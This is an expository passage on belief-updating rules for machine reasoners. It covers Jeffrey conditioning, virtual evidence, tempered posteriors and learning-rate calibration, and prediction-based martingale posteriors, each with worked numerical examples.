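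In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, Wagner (2021) reports an error in a passage where Jeffrey used relevance quotients to make successive updates commute. A relevance quotient is the new probability divided by the old one. In the table, moving A from 50 to 60 per cent gives quotients of 1.2 for A and 0.8 for not-A. But when A is at 52 per cent, applying those quotients gives 62.4 per cent for A and 38.4 per cent for not-A. These add up to 100.8 per cent, a problem that doesn't arise with ratios of odds.

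The word "atomic" in the uniformity rule matters too. Suppose a glimpse of a cloth has likelihood 0.6 if the cloth is green, 0.3 if it is blue and 0.1 if it is violet. The glimpse favours green over not-green by 2:1 for someone who has ruled out violet, but by 3:1 for someone who thinks blue and violet equally probable. A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior only if each side is a single hypothesis or a group of hypotheses that all give the input the same likelihood. Otherwise the input should have a separate likelihood for each colour.

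The format therefore determines how far the update rule separates from the prior. When the system learns a proposition for certain, the likelihoods are already part of its prior in the wide sense, and the only outside input is that the proposition is true. With virtual evidence, an outside source supplies the likelihood ratio and the system applies it to its old odds, so a designer can revise the ratio and the odds independently. With a Jeffrey update, the system's earlier opinion of B has no effect on its later one, so whoever supplied the 60 per cent must already have done that part of the updating. Demski considers virtual evidence equivalent to Jeffrey's format but more practical, partly because Bayesians object to a proposition moving to 90 per cent without explanation. The equivalence holds only for a system that can access its own prior for B, which it needs to convert between the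 formats.

### Combining the reports of two experts

Suppose a system gives a hypothesis odds of 3:1. One expert reports evidence of 4:1 in its favour, and another reports evidence of 1:2, which counts against it. The system multiplies:

3 × 4 × 1/2 = 6

The new odds are 6:1, or about 86 per cent.

This multiplication assumes that the reports are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning the first expert's report doesn't change the probability of the second. The reports can still be correlated overall, and those of competent experts will be, because both respond to the truth. The assumption fails when two experts have read the same study. If each reports 4:1 based only on that study, the system should finish at 12:1, but multiplying both reports gives 48:1.

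The reports must also leave out the experts' own priors. Suppose both experts started at 3:1, like the system, and ended at 4:1 and 1:2. Dividing their final odds by their starting odds gives likelihood ratios of 4:3 and 1:6 for their evidence. Combining these with the system's prior gives odds of 2:3, a probability of 40 per cent. Treating the experts' final odds as likelihood ratios would give 86 per cent. A system that gathers opinions should ask its sources how much their evidence changed their odds, and what that evidence was. A teacher can use the same format to give feedback on a question for which the system's model has no observations.

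A single observer can break the independence condition too. *Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018) adapts an objection that Daniel Garber made to Field. Someone glances at a tablecloth in a dim room, and their probability that it is green rises from 0.3 to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. They then glance again from the same spot and learn almost nothing new. If every such glance multiplies the odds by 3.5, the probability still rises to 0.84, and a few more identical glances will make them nearly certain.

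Field's proposal assigns a fixed ratio to each type of experience, which makes the order of experiences irrelevant but counts repeated experiences as if they were new. This is awkward because, as Schwarz reports, Jonathan Weisberg uses a result of Wagner's to show that no other systematic proposal makes the order irrelevant. James Hawthorne avoided the double counting by letting the input depend on earlier experiences as well as present beliefs, so the system has to keep a record of those experiences.

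### Whether something certain lies underneath

Schwarz thinks the repeated glance shows that Jeffrey's account is incomplete. Jeffrey never explained how an experience and earlier beliefs should determine the number x. Rudolf Carnap raised this difficulty, now called the input problem, in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. Without an answer, Jeffrey's rule adds nothing to what coherence already requires of someone whose conditional probabilities have stayed fixed.

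Schwarz's own answer starts from the design of a robot whose light sensor produces a signal that two arrangements of objects cause equally often. Programming the robot to assign each arrangement a probability of 1/2 whenever the signal arrives would erase any earlier evidence, such as evidence that favoured the first arrangement by 9:1. The robot should instead store the probability of the signal under each arrangement and apply Bayes' theorem, which leaves the odds at 9:1. It should also be able to learn that its sensor behaves differently in different places, so these likelihoods belong among its ordinary, revisable beliefs, and the update is then just conditionalization on the signal.

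The robot can do this without knowing any electrochemistry. The proposition that becomes certain can be a bare tag, such as "A" or "B", which the robot links to a type of signal. Tags also deal with the repeated glance, because after one tag the robot can expect the same tag from the same spot whatever colour the cloth is, so the second tag has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, gives a more general defense of treating evidence as certain. He argues that Jeffrey learning is just one type of Bayesian learning if learning can change which propositions a learner has, as well as their probabilities, or if a learner can update on more propositions than those whose probabilities it updates.

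Defenders of Jeffrey's view can cite people who have no such proposition. Konek describes a histopathologist who looks at stained cells and becomes 80 per cent confident of a particular carcinoma. She is responding to specific features of the cells, but she may be unable to say which ones, and she had no earlier opinion about how probable they were. Her visual system processed them without making them available to her reasoning. Jeffrey thought recognition of faces, voices and food was typically like this. The engineer's boundary between raw input and reasoning may not exist in a brain, where every stage receives a noisy version of the previous stage's output.

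Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, objects to restoring certainty for a different reason. An update can nearly always be redescribed as Bayesian afterwards, but this doesn't help a learner who is still looking for the right posterior. With virtual evidence, for example, a designer can add a proposition stating that an input of 3:2 arrived, and the update then obeys Bayes' theorem. But the 3:2 still came from outside, so the theorem played no part in finding it.

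For most machines, the certain format is still the better default. A program with an input log has the tags that Schwarz wants. Even a trained image classifier, whose features are as obscure as the pathologist's, outputs a score. Its designer can check past cases to see how often that score occurred with and without the disease, and the system can then conditionalize on receiving the score. The argument is weaker when nobody has such records, because an outside judgement of the ratio may then be the only one available. It is weakest for the results of the system's own long calculations, since the system usually has no earlier likelihoods for them. Radical probabilists exempt these updates because the system can't foresee them.

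### When learning changes what is relevant

Both Jeffrey updating and virtual evidence on a single proposition are rigid, and Konek argues that rigidity fails almost everywhere. In his example, someone feels a tingling in their left arm and fears a heart attack, until a stranger points out that they have been leaning on that elbow for an hour. Leaning on an elbow was irrelevant to heart attacks before the tingling, but afterwards it is a good reason to calm down.

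A rigid update can't produce this change. If leaning was irrelevant to a heart attack before the update, it was equally probable with and without one. Rigidity preserves both probabilities, so leaning stays irrelevant. Suppose a heart attack has a probability of 1 per cent and leaning has an independent probability of 2 per cent. Tingling has a probability of 50 per cent if either is present and 1 per cent otherwise. A system that conditionalizes on the tingling raises the probability of a heart attack to about 20 per cent, then returns it to 1 per cent when it learns about the elbow. A system that uses a Jeffrey update to raise that probability to 20 per cent leaves it there after learning about the elbow.

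This objection comes from Weisberg. David Christensen made a related objection that background beliefs should influence the first effect an experience has on us, which Jeffrey's rule takes as given. Both objections appeal to holism about confirmation, the view that the support an experience gives depends on everything else one believes. Jeffrey was comfortable leaving the first effect to training in a laboratory or a degree programme. Christensen objected that this leaves an important part of justification outside the theory.

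*Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* defends Jeffrey's rule with a device Jeffrey suggested for other purposes. The system updates on all four combinations of heart attack and leaning, instead of on "heart attack" and "no heart attack" alone. Rigidity still holds within each combination, but the new weights can link the two propositions. In the invented case, likelihoods of 0.5 for the three combinations with a cause and 0.01 for the other give exactly the right answer. The paper concedes that this leaves more of the work to whoever supplies the weights. The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching 2,048 for one proposition with ten possible sources of error.

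Gallow proposed a different rule, holistic conditionalization, which makes the evidence depend on the background theory. Let each theory t come with the proposition e that the experience would establish if t were true. Then

new P(H) = the sum, over the theories, of old P(H | t and e) × old P(t)

Suppose a hat has a 0.2 probability of being red, and the lighting is normal with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. The hat looks red. In normal light, this shows that the hat is red, but in red light it shows nothing about the hat's colour. The rule therefore gives a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 that the hat is red. It also makes the lighting relevant to the hat's colour, as it must to meet Weisberg's objection.

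But the paper's main objection is that this rule leaves the probability of red lighting at 0.1. Every hat looks red in red light and only one in five does in normal light, so the experience should raise the probability of red lighting to about 0.36. The probability that the hat is red is then 0.71 instead of 0.92. Gallow anticipated this and offered a variant that multiplies each theory's probability by a measure of how well it predicted the evidence. If that measure is the probability of a red appearance under each theory, the variant gives 0.71, the same result as conditionalizing on the appearance.

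Konek's alternative, which he calls J-Kon, uses the learner's estimates of conditional chance, meaning how probable one proposition objectively is given another. He argues that for any other policy a learner might follow, there is a J-Kon sequence of beliefs that has higher expected total epistemic value under every possible assignment of chances. He also shows that J-Kon is equivalent to a restricted form of superconditioning, which is conditionalization in a larger space of propositions. So the holists are right that rigid updates on a few everyday propositions lose information, and the best-supported replacement behaves like conditionalization on a proposition missing from the original space.

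### How a proposition came to be true

Yablo argues against rigidity even for evidence that becomes certain. In his example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin. Conditionalizing on the news that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads raises the probability of three heads from 1/8 to 1/6. Yablo agrees with this figure if the news came from a sign stating only that the two coins didn't both land tails.

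Now suppose the observer sees either Al's or Betty's coin land heads but can't tell whose it is, while the other stays hidden. The hidden coin has an even chance of heads, so the probability that both landed heads is 1/2, not 1/3, and the probability of three heads is 1/4. If the observer sees heads twice, possibly on the same coin, the probability of three heads can be higher. It is 3/8 if the observer thinks each coin had a 3/4 chance of being seen. In every version, the observer becomes certain that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads.

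Yablo's replacement, active conditioning, lets a learning event determine both the new probability of E and how that probability is divided among E's truthmakers, the facts that could make it true. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same situations may therefore justify different updates. "No Fs are G" and "No Gs are F" are logically equivalent, but checking the first means examining Fs and checking the second means examining Gs, and the learner may notice different things in each case. If Yablo is right, an update rule needs more information about E than the prior can hold, because a prior assigns both sentences the same probability.

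The orthodox reply, as with the pointer and its sensor, is to conditionalize on how the news arrived. Here, conditionalizing on "the coin on the left landed heads" gives 1/4 without any new rule. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this, but he doubts whether people can describe the circumstances of their own learning well enough to reason from them, since some of those circumstances may register only below awareness. For machines, the doubt matters mainly when one program passes "A or B" to another and discards the record of how it got that information.

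### Evidence that only compares

Some evidence has no obvious likelihood and supplies no new probability. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* (Zhao, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who firmly believes that a new virus is less contagious than SARS. She then sees her neighbour, a respected doctor, taking precautions at least as strict as during the SARS years. Alice had no prior over what her neighbour might do, but she takes this to mean that catching the new virus is at least as likely as catching SARS.

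Zhao's rules take statements of the form "A is at least as likely as B". If the system's probabilities already satisfy the statement, they stay the same. Otherwise, the rules move probability from B to A and keep the proportions within each. Zhao illustrates this with a fair die and the statement that a 1 is at least as likely as a 3, 4 or 5 taken together. The conservative version moves just enough probability to make the two sides equal, so a 1 gets 1/3 and each of the other three gets 1/9. This is the smallest change that satisfies the statement under Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A radical version moves all of it, giving a 1 probability 2/3 and the other three zero, so that no later statement can overturn the comparison. Both versions give the same result as conditionalization when the statement is that some event is no more likely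 than an impossibility.

Zhao requires order not to matter for statements that neither reinforce nor contradict each other, but for other statements it can matter a good deal. Suppose the system next receives the statement that a 2 is at least as likely as a 1. Under the conservative rule both move to 1/4, which makes the earlier statement false under the system's probabilities. In the opposite order, the statement about 1 and 2 would have changed nothing, and the other statement would have ended up true. Zhao calls this recency bias and shows that repetition can reduce it. If the system receives the two statements alternately, the probabilities of a 1, of a 2, and of the group of three all approach 5/18, where both statements hold.

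The rule has a more serious weakness if the system can anticipate what it might hear. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.6 and B, the only alternative, 0.4, and knows that an expert is about to say which is at least as likely as the other. Hearing "A" leaves A at 0.6, while hearing "B" lowers it to 0.5. The expected probability of A after the expert speaks is therefore below 0.6 unless the system is sure the expert will say "A", so the rule violates the martingale property and a bookie can profit. Zhao's decision maker avoids this problem only because she has no probabilities for the statements she might receive. A designer can defend the rule for surprises like Alice's neighbour, but a system that regularly consults the same expert will soon have enough records to estimate likelihoods for what that expert says.

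## Setting the strength of updating apart from the prior

Multiplying the old odds by a likelihood ratio gives both of them full weight. A designer may want something else, perhaps because the source of the ratios exaggerates, or because the old odds are out of date. The simplest way to allow for this is to keep the prior and the ratio, and give each an exponent:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

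The exponent a is the prior weight, and a Bayesian has a = b = 1. Testers can fit both exponents to an existing system, such as a language model, but a designer can choose them.

### What each exponent does

Suppose the prior odds of H are 1:4, a probability of 0.2, and the evidence favours H by 8:1. A Bayesian moves to odds of 2:1, a probability of 0.67. With a = 0.4 and b = 1, the prior odds move towards even before the evidence multiplies them, and the system ends at 0.82. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the evidence counts as only 2.8:1, and the system ends at 0.41.

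A Bayesian who started at 0.36 would also have moved to 0.82, so after one update a low prior weight looks the same as a different prior. The difference appears when the system updates again, because the exponent then applies to everything it has learned so far. With a = 0.4, a piece of evidence has an exponent of 1 when it arrives, 0.4 after one more update and 0.16 after two, and the exponent keeps shrinking towards zero.

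This makes the order of the evidence matter. If the system starts at even odds and receives evidence of 8:1 for H, then 8:1 against, it finishes with a probability of 0.22 for H. Reversing the order gives 0.78. A Bayesian finishes at 0.5 either way, and so does a system with b = 0.5, because b scales every piece of evidence equally and permanently.

A low prior weight has two other odd effects. A message with a ratio of 1:1, which is not evidence for or against H, still moves the system from 0.2 to 0.36, so the designer has to define what counts as an update. And if every message carries evidence of 8:1, the odds never pass 32:1, a probability of 0.97, however many messages arrive. Forgetting can still be useful when H can change, such as whether a machine has a fault today. But a model in which faults come and go would make old evidence fade with time instead of with the number of messages.

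The exponent b gives exactly the right posterior in at least one case. Suppose a faulty sensor logs every coin toss twice, and the system treats the entries as independent. Seven heads in ten tosses become fourteen heads in twenty entries. Setting b to 0.5 gives the posterior the system would have reached from a correct log.

### A loss in place of a likelihood

Statisticians also reached the exponent b from problems in which nobody could write a credible likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replaced the likelihood with a loss, a number for how badly a hypothesis fits an observation:

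posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × loss)

The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side has to be rescaled to sum to one. Statisticians call w the learning rate, but it is unrelated to the step size used in training neural networks. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, then exp(−w × loss) is the likelihood raised to the power w. In that case w is the same as b, and the result is a tempered posterior, also called a power posterior. When w = 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

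Suppose a system estimates the median time a courier takes, and considers only 20 and 30 minutes. The natural loss for a median is the absolute error, which the system can use without assigning a probability to each possible delivery time. A delivery that takes 22 minutes has a loss of 2 under the first hypothesis and 8 under the second, so with w = 0.1 it favours 20 minutes by e^0.6, or about 1.8:1. Deliveries that take 90 and 900 minutes each favour 30 minutes by about 2.7:1, so a single lost parcel can't dominate the estimate.

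It did need w. If w = 1, the 22-minute delivery favours the first hypothesis by about 400:1. If someone then measures the times in hours without changing w, the ratio drops to 1.1:1. A loss shows which hypothesis fits better, but its units are arbitrary, so it doesn't determine how far to update.

Bissiri and colleagues derive the rule in four steps:

1. Choosing a posterior is a decision. The best one minimizes the sum of two penalties, for poor fit to the data and for distance from the prior.
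2. The first penalty is the average loss under the new beliefs.
3. Updating on one observation and then another must give the same result as updating on both together, with their losses added. This is their coherence requirement.
4. Coherence forces the second penalty to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure behind Zhao's conservative rule. The sum is then smallest at the prior times exp(−loss), rescaled.

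The coherence requirement excludes any prior weight other than one, since a second update would discount the first observation. Any learning rate w satisfies the requirement, because exp(−w × first loss) × exp(−w × second loss) equals exp(−w × total loss). The derivation therefore determines the form of the rule but not its strength.

One of their examples concerns 918 people with colon cancer. A full Bayesian model linking genes with survival must describe how the underlying risk of death changes over time, even if nobody is interested in that. Their loss uses only the order of events.

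*Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* (2019) raises several objections to the derivation. The fourth step assumes that the distance is an f-divergence, which excludes many standard measures without a clear philosophical reason. The derivation also needs losses that add up across observations. And when no hypothesis is true, the posterior has to be the plausibility that a hypothesis is the best available, as defined by the loss, rather than the probability that it is true.

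### Adding a divergence and a set of allowed posteriors

*Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) keeps the idea of minimizing two penalties and gives up the coherence requirement. Besides a prior, its "Rule of Three" asks the designer for:

- a loss, which the designer can change if the model is wrong;
- a divergence, which measures distance from the prior, and which the designer can change if the prior is unreliable;
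- a set of allowed posteriors, which the designer can make smaller if computing is expensive.

Ordinary Bayesian updating uses the negative log-likelihood, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and every possible distribution. Tempering with w = 0.5 amounts to doubling the divergence.

Changing the loss can make a large difference. With a normal likelihood, an observation influences the posterior more the further it lies from the rest. The paper shows the effect with an algorithm that looks for boundaries between layers of rock in measurements taken while drilling a well. The standard Bayesian version reports extra boundaries at outliers, but a version with a robust loss doesn't.

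Changing the divergence can break coherence. If the second penalty is half the squared distance between the old probabilities and the new, the system subtracts each hypothesis's loss from its probability, shifts the results by a common amount so that they sum to one, and sets any that would be negative to zero. *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* derives the same additive rule from different premises. For example, three hypotheses might start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One piece of evidence adds 0.3 to the second and takes 0.3 from the third, and another does the reverse, so together they cancel. But a system that processes them one at a time in that order moves to 0.45, 0.55 and 0, and then to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. In the opposite order, it returns to where it started.

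Unlike conditionalization, the additive rule can raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. *Generalized Variational Inference* also defends the loss of coherence in general, arguing that coherence is desirable only if the prior is exactly right and computing power is unlimited. That is reasonable for someone who analyses one data set once. But a system that receives evidence continually would need to keep its original prior and accumulated losses and recompute its beliefs from them, as in the ur-prior design. Otherwise, its beliefs will depend on how the evidence was divided.

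### Ten tosses at half strength

The table compares two learning rates for seven heads in ten tosses, with a uniform prior over the coin's bias.

| | Rate 1 | Rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Standard deviation of the bias | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Probability that the coin favours heads | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The lower rate hardly changes the forecast but noticeably increases the uncertainty about the coin's bias. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecast is 0.70 at both rates, but the standard deviation is 0.020 at the lower rate and 0.014 at the higher one.

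The drawback is that no likelihood for a two-sided coin produces the right-hand column. Such a likelihood would have to make the probability of heads proportional to √b and the probability of tails proportional to √(1 − b), where b is the bias. The two probabilities must sum to one at every bias. For them to do so at biases of 0 and 1, both constants of proportionality must be one, but then the probabilities sum to about 1.41 at a bias of 0.5.

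This drawback does not arise in some models. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) note in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* that tempering a normal model with a known variance is standard Bayesian inference with a rescaled likelihood. When there are only two hypotheses, tempering is also equivalent to standard Bayesian inference with a different likelihood. Suppose the 8:1 evidence has probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. A system with b = 0.5 updates exactly like a Bayesian who thinks those probabilities are 0.63 and 0.22.

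If the system learns as though the figures were 0.63 and 0.22 but still predicts with 0.8 and 0.1, it expects to see the evidence 24 per cent of the time, and the average of its possible posteriors is 0.18 instead of its present 0.20. This violates the martingale property, and a bettor using the Dutch book against plans would win about $6 for certain on $100 tickets. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) holds that anyone who updates this way must be prepared to post odds like any other Bayesian, so it is hard to dismiss the loss by saying that a generalised posterior was never meant for betting. If a designer thinks 0.8 and 0.1 exaggerate the evidence, correcting them is better than adding an exponent, because it also corrects the predictions.

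### What a lower rate buys when the model is wrong

The best-known case for tempering comes from linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of others. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) applied Bayesian inference to data with varying noise levels, using a model that assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior put its weight on increasingly complex models instead of concentrating on a good simple one. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate by checking how well earlier observations predict later ones. It tends to choose a low rate when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and they describe its results on their data as quite encouraging.

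McLatchie, Fong and colleagues are more sceptical in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024). They proved that in large samples the rate has almost no effect on predictions, whether or not the model is correct. In a simulation with normal data, they tried rates from 0.01 to 100 and found that accuracy barely changed over a wide range, even in moderate samples. This is because, as with the 1,000 tosses, making an already narrow posterior somewhat wider or narrower leaves its average in the same place.

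The two results are compatible because the proof assumes that the posterior concentrates around a single best value as data accumulate, and SafeBayes is most useful before this happens. McLatchie and colleagues also accept that tempering can improve predictions in small samples.

Neither result makes tempering a general cure for misspecification. An exponent changes how quickly a system chooses among its hypotheses but adds no new ones. When the model allowed only biases of 1/3 and 2/3 and the coin was fair, a lower rate only slowed the swings. McLatchie and colleagues similarly point out that forecasts remain miscalibrated if even the best hypothesis in the model is miscalibrated. They cite a proposal by Wu and Martin to temper the forecasts as well as the learning.

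### Choosing the rate

Lee and colleagues say that the obvious Bayesian approach, giving the learning rate a prior and learning it along with everything else, doesn't work. One reason is that the fit would look best at a rate of zero, where the system ignores its data. In the coin example, seven heads and three tails in a particular order have a probability of at most 0.0022 under any bias, and raising that number to a lower power always makes it larger. Bissiri and colleagues suggest adding a term that penalizes low rates, but somebody then has to choose the strength of that term.

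They also offer ways to set the rate from the prior. If an expert judges that the prior is worth ten observations, each new observation should get a tenth of the prior's weight. Another method chooses the rate so that the average loss from one observation matches the average penalty under the prior. For squared error and a normal prior, this gives the same rate as a normal likelihood would, and the rate adjusts automatically to the units.

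The learning rate can still depend heavily on judgement. Bissiri and colleagues called it "quite stable" in their analysis of voting in sixteen southern US states, but two reasonable-looking calibrations gave 0.0036 and 0.0012. Tripling the rate cubes every evidence ratio, so 20:1 becomes 8,000:1.

Most other methods use data to set the rate, but their aims differ. Lee and colleagues hold back some observations and score each rate on them. Scoring the observations one at a time favours good predictions, while scoring them jointly favours a posterior that covers the best-fitting parameter value. Predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to the rate. When McLatchie and colleagues chose rates by cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out an observation and predicts it, small samples mostly led to a rate of zero or infinity. Lee and colleagues reply that their setting is different because they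 hold the training sample fixed while the held-back sample grows, so information about the rate keeps accumulating.

Much of the work from 2026 aims to make error bars accurate. Generalized posterior calibration, which Syring and Martin introduced, looks for the learning rate at which a 95 per cent interval contains the target in 95 per cent of resampled data sets. This is slow because it requires recomputing the posterior for many data sets and rates. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) reduces the computation by reweighting existing draws from the posterior. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) sets the rate using one quantity of interest that the user chooses, so that the quantity's posterior variance matches an estimate of how much its posterior mean would vary from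 sample to sample.

*Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) multiplied the calibrated learning rate of one generalised posterior by factors from 0.25 to 4. Lower rates made the intervals wider than necessary, and higher rates made them miss the target far too often. The method the paper proposes has no learning rate.

A single rate may also not suit every parameter. Suppose a system estimates the biases of two coins, and its sensor logs each flip of the first coin once and each flip of the second coin twice. The first coin needs a rate of 1 and the second a rate of 0.5. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) gives the general, restrictive condition under which one rate can correct the uncertainty about several parameters at once. The paper instead shifts and rescales the computed posterior, so that the starting rate no longer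 matters in large samples.

Automatic calibration can miss the double-logging sensor's duplicates. A method that resamples log entries one by one treats them all as independent, as the system did, and will recommend a rate near 1. Resampling whole tosses would reveal the problem, but only someone who already suspected it would think to resample that way. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) gives large-sample guarantees that hold however the rate depends on the data, but describes practical recommendations for choosing the rate as an open question. A designer who knows why the evidence is overcounted should use that reason to set the rate. Otherwise, a coverage check is the better default, provided that the units it resamples are independent.

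### Which of these rules are Bayesian after relabelling

A system with b = 0.5 behaves like a Bayesian that squares its prior odds, updates, and then takes the square root of the result. In the update from 0.2 to 0.41, squaring the prior odds of 1:4 gives 1:16, multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives 1:2, and taking the square root gives about 0.71:1, or a probability of 0.41.

The economist Martin Cripps characterized rules of this type in 2019. His main condition, divisibility, requires that updating on two pieces of information together give the same posterior as updating on them one after the other. If an agent satisfies this and some more technical conditions, its updating follows Bayes' rule after a suitable transformation of its beliefs. A rule that gives the prior a weight of 0.4 fails divisibility, and no transformation can make it Bayesian.

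Chauvin (2021), in *Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating*, extends the idea to beliefs that aren't probabilities. In his example, a woman says after various months of rain that her risk of flooding "is small", that there is "some risk", or that the risk "is real". If these mean 1, 3 and 8 per cent, her changes of mind follow Bayes' rule for suitable probabilities of rain. He proves that a rule is Bayesian after relabelling exactly when it meets three main axioms and three technical ones. The main axioms are:

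- the order of the inputs makes no difference;
- the same input never takes two different beliefs to the same belief;
- repeating an input never has the same effect as receiving it once.

A man who calls the risk "high" after any wet month and "low" after any dry one fails all three, as does any rule that adopts the latest report. A system that moves halfway towards each new opinion fails the first. Starting at 0.2, it ends at 0.45 after hearing 0.8 and then 0.4, but at 0.55 after hearing them in the opposite order. Chauvin shows that averaging passes if the system stores a strength with each opinion and weights by it. The tempered coin also passes, although no likelihood produces it. This is because relabelling every half-toss as a whole one turns its beliefs into those of an ordinary Bayesian.

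A rule can fail the axioms and still be Bayesian in the everyday sense. For example, conditionalizing on evidence that rules out hypotheses can take two different priors to the same certainty, which violates the second axiom. Chauvin's Bayesians avoid this because every signal they receive is possible under every hypothesis.

Passing the axioms doesn't make the stated probabilities safe to act on either. A system that reports 0.41 will buy and sell bets at 0.41, and a bookie can trade with it at that price without first squaring the odds to recover the hidden Bayesian's 0.33. The axioms help find rules that lose information or depend on order, but a designer still has to check the probabilities.

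Other economists put their axioms on choices instead of beliefs. The Anscombe–Aumann theorem is a standard result that derives probabilities from preferences among bets. Chauvin reports that Epstein generalized it to cover people whose updating leads them to abandon earlier plans. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni extended this result in 2008 to people who update repeatedly. These results connect a non-Bayesian rule to behaviour, which matters to a tester who can see an agent's choices before and after the evidence but not its probabilities.

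## Writing an update rule without writing a prior

Rules that add exponents and losses still start from a prior that somebody wrote down. A designer can instead write only the system's predictions, like the programmer who codes (k + 1)/(n + 2) for the coin. Rearranging that formula turns it into a running correction:

new = old + (outcome − old) / (n + 3)

The outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and n is the number of tosses before this one. The prediction moves a third of the way towards the first outcome, a quarter of the way towards the second, and a thirteenth of the way towards the eleventh. The program stores only its latest prediction and a count of the tosses, not a probability distribution over the coin's bias.

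### The prior behind a prediction rule

The predictions imply beliefs about the bias anyway. Under this rule, the probability that the first n tosses all land heads is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

A prior over biases gives the same answer only if the average of b^n under that prior is 1/(n + 1), and only the uniform prior satisfies this for every n. More generally, Bruno de Finetti's representation theorem shows that if the predictions for an endless sequence of tosses are exchangeable, exactly one prior over biases yields them.

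So the programmer chose a uniform prior by choosing where the predictions start and how fast the steps shrink. The formula (k + 10)/(n + 20) also starts at 1/2, but its step size is 1/(n + 21). It is equivalent to a prior worth twenty tosses, half of them heads.

### A step that never shrinks

Suppose the programmer uses a fixed step of 0.25 instead, perhaps because the coin might change:

new = old + 0.25 × (outcome − old)

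If the prediction starts at 0.5, it moves to 0.625 and then 0.469 after heads then tails, and to 0.375 and then 0.531 after tails then heads. The order matters because the latest toss always counts most. With the original formula, the prediction returns to 0.5 in either order.

The fixed-step rule satisfies the martingale property under its own probabilities. A prediction of p rises by 0.25 × (1 − p) with probability p and falls by 0.25 × p with probability 1 − p, so its expected change is zero. But the rule isn't exchangeable, which first shows at the third toss. Heads-tails and tails-heads both have probability 0.1875, but heads-heads-tails has probability 0.088 and tails-heads-heads has 0.100, a difference that no prior over fixed biases can reproduce.

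The rule still has a prior in the wide sense. Multiplying its predictions gives every sequence of tosses a probability, and conditionalizing on the observed tosses reproduces the fixed-step predictions. An orthodox Bayesian could therefore count the system as Bayesian, with an odd belief that each head makes further heads more likely.

By the system's own probabilities, its predictions must eventually settle, because a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability one. They can settle only at 0 or 1, because any prediction in between keeps moving with every toss. A prediction of 0.7, for example, moves by at least 0.075 each time. The system is therefore certain that the coin will eventually start landing the same way forever, and its probability that this will be heads equals its current prediction.

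If the coin has a fixed bias of 0.7, the predictions fluctuate indefinitely around 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. The system's belief about the coin's long-run behavior fluctuates with them. A fixed step may be sensible for forecasting the next toss of a coin whose bias drifts, but nobody should use the long-run beliefs it implies.

To learn a fixed bias, the system needs steps that shrink at a suitable rate. The squares of the steps must have a finite sum, or the predictions will keep swinging. The steps must also add up to infinity, or the system will stop learning too soon. With steps of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, an endless run of heads would never take the prediction past about 0.71. Steps of 1/(n + 3) meet both conditions.

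### Reading uncertainty from simulated data

The original formula gives the same 2/3 after one head as after seven heads in ten tosses, and a programmer with no posterior over biases needs some other way to tell how firm each prediction is. Fong, Holmes and Walker provided one in *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021). They treat uncertainty about a quantity as uncertainty about the data that nobody has seen yet, since anyone who had all the data could simply calculate the quantity. The procedure has four steps:

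1. Take the real data and the rule's prediction for the next observation.
2. Draw a simulated observation from that prediction, and update the prediction as if the observation were real.
3. Repeat until the data set is very long, then calculate the quantity of interest.
4. Start again from the real data many times, and collect the results.

The distribution of those results is the martingale posterior. With the original formula and seven heads in ten tosses, each run ends with a different long-run share of heads. The shares average 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.13, matching the standard Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) traces the general argument to Joseph Doob in 1949. The martingale posterior and the standard Bayesian posterior are the same whenever the sequence is exchangeable.

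Statisticians call the method prior-free, but *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) uses the word narrowly, to mean that nobody specifies an explicit prior on the model's parameter. The predictions can still contain strong assumptions. Suppose the programmer removes the imaginary head and tail and predicts k/n, the share of heads so far. Each simulated toss then repeats a randomly chosen earlier one. In the long run, this gives the same answer as the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin published in 1981. After seven heads in ten tosses, the results look reasonable, with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.14. But after three heads in three tosses, every simulated toss is a head, and the method reports no uncertainty.

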